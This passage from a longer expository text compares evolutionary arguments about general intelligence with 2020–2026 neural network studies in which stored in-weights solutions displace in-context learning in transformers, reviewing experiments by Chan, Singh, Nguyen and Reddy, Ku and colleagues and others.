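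In the earlier calculation, special-case adaptations could not keep up if slightly more than one encounter in 10,000 changed to a new kind each generation. For most animals, that much change has to come from climate, predators or competitors. A lineage that keeps inventing tools, foods and social arrangements can produce that much change itself, so its general capacity helps maintain the conditions that make that capacity useful.

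This feedback cannot explain how general intelligence began, because a species has to be fairly inventive before it changes its own surroundings so quickly. In a less inventive species, specialised adaptations can keep up with change, and general intelligence may never spread. Once a species is inventive enough, each increase in intelligence makes a further increase more valuable, until the burden on the body becomes too great. Two species with slightly different starting abilities could therefore end up with very different levels of intelligence.

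Intelligence can also make life more predictable. Stored grain protects people against bad harvests, and houses protect them against the weather. A cognitive niche keeps selecting for general ability only if people create new problems faster than they and their culture remove old ones. That balance may have changed several times, for example when farming brought steadier food along with crowding, new diseases and larger societies.

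## Neural networks in which stored solutions replace general ones, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can train a neural network many times and watch whether a narrow way of solving a task replaces a general one, whereas they cannot rerun human evolution. Training gradually changes a network's weights, the strengths of its connections, somewhat as selection changes a lineage's genes. The weights then stay fixed when the trained network handles a new input, as an animal's genes do during its life. Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models.

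### One task with two solutions

In a typical experiment, the network is given a few handwritten characters, each followed by a numbered label. It is then given one more character, the query, and has to supply its label. If the query is a new drawing of an example labelled 24, the network can find the matching example and copy its label. This is in-context learning, which uses examples in the input to solve a task without changing the weights. If that character has had the label 24 throughout training, the network may instead have stored the pairing, so that it can answer without using the examples. This is in-weights learning, which stores a task's solution in the weights.

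Both methods give the answer 24, so researchers cannot tell from success during training which one the network uses. They can find out by relabelling the characters 0 and 1 at random, which makes the stored labels useless, or by leaving out the matching character, so that there is nothing to copy.

Copying also works for characters that were not in the network's training data, so in-context learning resembles a general-purpose ability, and each stored label resembles a specialised adaptation. The resemblance is loose, because copying a label is a much narrower skill than reasoning. Training also has to build the copying ability into the weights, just as evolution has to build a brain that can learn.

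### Agents that learn not to learn

An earlier study asked when training produces an agent that learns at all. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, gave simulated agents two levers and a lifetime of *T* pulls. One lever always paid 0. The other paid an average amount that changed from one lifetime to the next, with a mean of −1 across lifetimes. An agent that tries the uncertain lever *n* times, then keeps to whichever lever looks better, can expect a total of

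−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × *G*,

where *G* is the average gain from each later pull, counting zero whenever the agent returns to the safe lever. An agent that never experiments scores 0.

If the agent can learn the lever's average payment exactly from a single pull, the formula gives the shortest lifetime in which trying the lever is worthwhile. When the average varies widely between lifetimes (a standard deviation of 2), a lifetime of four pulls is long enough. When it varies little (a standard deviation of 0.5), the uncertain lever is the better one in only 2 per cent of lifetimes, and a lifetime must last at least 237 pulls. If payments are noisy, the agent learns less from one pull, so these minimum lifetimes are longer.

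Not learning can therefore be best either because the same choice is nearly always right, or because the right choice varies a great deal but takes too long to find. Lange and Sprekeler's trained networks behaved much as the mathematics implied, and the change between not learning and learning was abrupt. For conditions near that boundary, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some never tried the uncertain lever, while others explored and learned.

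They found a similar pattern in a maze with a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards whose locations changed between lifetimes. Agents trained for short lives went straight to the small reward, while agents trained for longer lives searched for the larger ones. A short life can favour a fixed response that is often far from the best, so an animal's failure to learn need not mean that good specialised adaptations have made learning unnecessary. The inflexible agents also hadn't gained the ability to learn and then lost it, so nothing had displaced it.

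### Training data that produce in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated why transformers acquire in-context learning without being trained for it. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. In their standard experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could always have stored the label.

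In-context learning appeared only when the data contained many different characters and these came in bursts, with several examples of the query's character in the same sequence. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened storage. In-context learning also grew stronger when a character's label varied between sequences but stayed the same within each one, which is the kind of change that favours learning in Stephens's account of animals. Recurrent networks of the same size, which process a sequence one item at a time, never acquired the ability, so the data alone were not sufficient.

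Most of these transformers developed one method at the expense of the other. The network developed both when a character's frequency was proportional to 1/rank, as in the earlier world of 1,000 cases and, roughly, as with words in a language. It kept a strong ability to learn in context and stored labels for the ten most common of the 12,800 classes, which the researchers had produced by rotating and flipping characters from a smaller collection. Those ten classes make up about 29 per cent of such a distribution.

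A steeper skew in class frequencies weakened in-context learning. If a class's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the ten most common classes make up about 94 per cent of the examples, leaving few that need a general method, as in the earlier example where each frequency was half the one before.

### The general method fades

The 2022 experiments stopped after about 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then faded, while the networks slowly became better at answering from what they had stored during training. The training error kept falling throughout, so a developer who tracked only that error would not have noticed in-context learning fading.

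Every training sequence still contained a matching character, so copying would still have worked. The decline also appeared in the test with random labels, where stored labels did not help, so the networks had become worse at in-context learning, not just less likely to use it on familiar characters. In evolutionary terms, this looks like a specialised adaptation displacing a general ability, which then decayed.

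Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect, but using more characters slowed the decline in in-context learning. Making the networks wider, which gives them more room to carry information between layers, also slowed it. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on tasks that allowed only one method, extra width consistently helped storage but not in-context learning. They concluded that the two methods probably compete for space, and that a wider network reduces the competition. In-context learning peaked much later and faded slowly when character frequencies were proportional to 1/rank, but never appeared when they were proportional to 1/rank², which resembles pre-emption.

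With moderate L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, in-context learning lasted as long as the researchers continued training, and storage declined instead. This suggests that storing thousands of labels takes larger weights than copying does, so the penalty affected storage more.

### Speed, rarity and the value of copying

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that a small transformer stored the labels and never learned to copy when it had far fewer than about 10,000 items to label, but learned to copy when it had far more. The difference came mainly from the speed of learning rather than a shortage of space to store labels.

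In their simplified model, separate parts of the network store and copy, and the network adds their outputs. Early in training, the copying part improves at a rate proportional to *c*, the average probability that the storing part gives to the wrong label. With two possible labels, *c* starts at about 0.5. Once the storing part gives the right label a probability of 99 per cent, *c* is 0.01, and copying develops roughly 50 times more slowly than at the start. If storage becomes almost perfect first, copying never emerges. *c* therefore has much the same role as *U*, the share of uncovered encounters, in the worked example.

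In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, copying later disappeared if training penalised the weights that support copying more than the weights used for storage. This resembles the premise that a general-purpose ability remains a burden even when it is needed less. But Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade without any such penalty, so this kind of burden is not the only possible cause.

Rare items may protect in-context learning only for a time. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that uses either in-context learning or an answer stored in its weights, whichever has the lower expected error on each input. The error of a stored answer falls as examples of that item accumulate, while the error of in-context learning cannot fall below a certain level because irrelevant examples in the input interfere with it. If stored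 answers eventually become more accurate, they replace in-context learning on common items first and on rare ones later.

Suppose a network must see an item 100 times before its stored answer is better than its general one. An item that makes up 1 per cent of the data will reach that point after 10,000 training examples, but an item that makes up one in 100,000 will need ten million. Storing another label adds no fixed burden in this model, unlike an adaptation in the worked example, so stored answers can displace general ones more easily.

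The theory does not settle what happens when both methods can become equally accurate. Chan, Chen and their co-authors found that, in some such cases, in-context learning persisted or the two methods coexisted. They also found that training Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model, to memorise particular data could reduce its in-context learning.

A network can memorise items only if they recur in training. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), each input had its own rule for assigning labels. Training used about 410 million of these rules, far too many for the network to memorise, so stored solutions could not displace in-context learning however long training lasted.

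### A direct test of the parallel with evolution

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, asked whether the conditions that favour plasticity in organisms also favour in-context learning. They compared the fading of in-context learning to genetic assimilation in Waddington's fruit flies. Their experiments varied the stability of the training environment, meaning how little the correct answers changed during training, and cue reliability, meaning how well the examples in an input indicated the correct answer.

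One task used Omniglot characters with the labels 0 and 1. The network saw two labelled characters, one from the same class as the query. The example labels were correct with probability *ρ*, which ranged from 0.5 (no information) to 1. After each training step, every character kept its true label with probability *γ* and otherwise switched to the other. The researchers expressed stability as *α* = 2*γ* − 1, so a stability of 0.999 means each label changed about once in 2,000 steps.

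The other task used a sinusoid, a regular wave. The network saw ten points and had to predict the wave's height at another position. Random noise made the points less reliable. At each step, the wave's size and horizontal position followed the rule

new value = *α* × old value + (1 − *α*) × random value.

With *α* = 1 the wave never changed, and with *α* = 0 each step brought an unrelated one.

The transformers had four layers, each with four attention heads, which let a network combine information from different places in its input. Ku and colleagues trained each network for 50,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step. They tested 273 combinations of settings with three random starting points for each, or 819 runs in all.

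To find out which method a network relied on, they gave it examples that contradicted the current training environment. They then measured its error against the answer implied by the examples (*E*₁) and against the answer that was correct in training (*E*₂). The preference score was

*E*₂ / (*E*₁ + *E*₂).

A network with an error of 0.1 against the examples and 0.9 against the training answer scores 0.9, which indicates strong reliance on in-context learning. A score near 0 indicates reliance on stored solutions. Unlike the 2023 test with random labels, this score measures which method the network uses when the two conflict, so a network with a low score may still be able to learn in context.

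Stable environments favoured stored solutions. In the sinusoid task, the preference for in-context learning fell steeply as stability increased, and networks relied almost entirely on storage when the wave stopped changing. In the character task, it fell mostly as stability approached 1. In volatile environments, networks relied on in-context learning if the examples were reliable.

A rough calculation shows why the characters had to be so stable. If every character is equally likely to be the query, each comes up about once in 13 steps. At a stability of 0.95, a network that stored every true label perfectly would still be right only about 80 per cent of the time when a character next appeared. At 0.999, it would be right about 99 per cent of the time. By Stephens's condition, storage should win only when its accuracy exceeds the reliability of the examples.

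When the example labels were always correct, networks relied mainly on in-context learning even in a completely stable environment. Biologists would expect plasticity to decline there because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may take a transformer almost no resources, or that storing the labels may be too hard to learn. The first explanation is plausible because a standard transformer does the same amount of computation whether or not its answer depends on the examples.

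The result may also be due to short training. These networks were trained on 6.4 million sequences over 50,000 steps, while Singh and colleagues ran most of their 2023 experiments for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning that lasts for 50,000 steps under complete stability might still fade later.

### Which method comes first

With a completely stable set of labels, the networks first relied on in-context learning and later moved towards using stored solutions. But in the sinusoid task at a stability of 0.8, they first relied on a stored approximation and later developed a strong preference for in-context learning, especially when the points were reliable.

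Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of acquiring each method, meaning how much error a network accumulates while learning it.

| | Character task | Sinusoid task |
|---|---|---|
| Stored solution | Labels for 1,623 characters | The shape of one wave |
| In-context solution | Find the match and copy its label | Fit a wave to ten points |
| Cheaper to acquire | In-context | Stored |
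| Observed order | In-context, then stored | Stored, then in-context |

For each method, they added up the error over a whole training run in an environment that strongly favoured that method. In both tasks, the networks first adopted the method with the lower total error.

To test this explanation, they made storage easier by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. This cut the average number of random draws needed to see every character at least once from about 13,000 to about 520. With the full set, at a stability of 0.999 and with 95 per cent of the example labels correct, networks relied mainly on in-context learning throughout. With 100 characters, the networks relied on storage at first and later switched to in-context learning.

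How hard each solution is to learn explains the start of that run better than the end. A perfectly updated store of 100 labels would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the examples, so the networks later switched to the less accurate source. This is possibly because the researchers reduced the size of the weight changes as training went on, which may have left the networks too slow to store labels that had just changed.

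The difficulty of acquiring a solution in a neural network is closer to the difficulty of evolving an ability in the first place. It differs from the lasting burden in the displacement argument and from the effort each individual spends on learning in evolutionary models. The neural network results therefore bear more on which solution evolves first than on whether selection later removes the other.

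### A replacement built from shared parts

The method that replaces in-context learning can combine stored knowledge with information from the input. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a two-layer transformer given two labelled characters and a query. After in-context learning had faded, the network did barely better than chance if the right label was missing from the input. If that label was present, even next to the wrong character, the network chose it 98.7 per cent of the time. It had stored which label belonged to each character, but it used the input as a list of possible answers.

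The hybrid reused much of the mechanism of in-context learning. During in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it, and the second layer finds the label whose character matches the query and copies it. In the hybrid, the first layer no longer attaches this information, and the second layer copies the label that training has associated with the query. The switch between methods took place almost entirely in the first layer, because when the researchers put the final version of the second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour hardly changed except at the very start of training.

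A network trained only on sequences that required in-context learning made very slow progress, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer taken from a network that had settled on the hybrid. Parts of a stored solution thus made a more general method easier to acquire, which is the reverse of the help that Hinton and Nowlan described. Ku and colleagues leave open whether early in-context learning also speeds up storage in transformers, which would be closer to the Baldwin effect.

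The order of training could still prevent the general method from appearing. Singh, Moskovitz and their co-authors first trained a network on sequences that only the hybrid could solve, then switched to sequences that either method could solve. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they waited until the hybrid had fully formed. This again resembles pre-emption.

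In the usual task, the matching example and the query are different drawings of the same character, so the match is imperfect. The researchers also tested using the same drawing for both, and in-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. A general method that is quick to learn can apparently survive if the narrower one is no more accurate.

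Rare cases also appear to be important in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which describes a two-layer transformer that learns to complete pairs of symbols. Its learning was concentrated in four patterns of weights. Three support in-context learning, and one stores each symbol's usual partner. In-context learning and recall of stored partners competed during training, but only in-context learning worked on the rare part of the data.

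### Where the analogy breaks down

Nearly all of these networks were small, and their tasks were artificial. Singh and colleagues extended their 2023 experiments to items taken from the vocabulary of real language models. In-context learning faded again, but the task was still to label items. They did not test large language models, which both store facts and learn in context. They suggested that language's many rare words and skewed word frequencies might explain why nobody had yet documented a similar loss in those models.

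Training also differs from natural selection. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then changes all the weights together. Selection depends on useful mutations arising. A network can therefore move from a general method to a stored solution through changes that a population might never make, as in Mayley's example of a behaviour that was easy to learn but hard to reach by mutation. Ku and colleagues claim only that the two processes respond similarly to predictable environments, not that transformers and organisms share a mechanism.

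The ability that disappeared was also much narrower than the one the displacement argument is about. Animals use learning for many tasks, whereas copying labels serves only one task in a network trained only to label characters. A closer test would train one network on many tasks that rely on the same in-context ability, make the answers to some of them permanent, and measure whether the ability declines on the rest.
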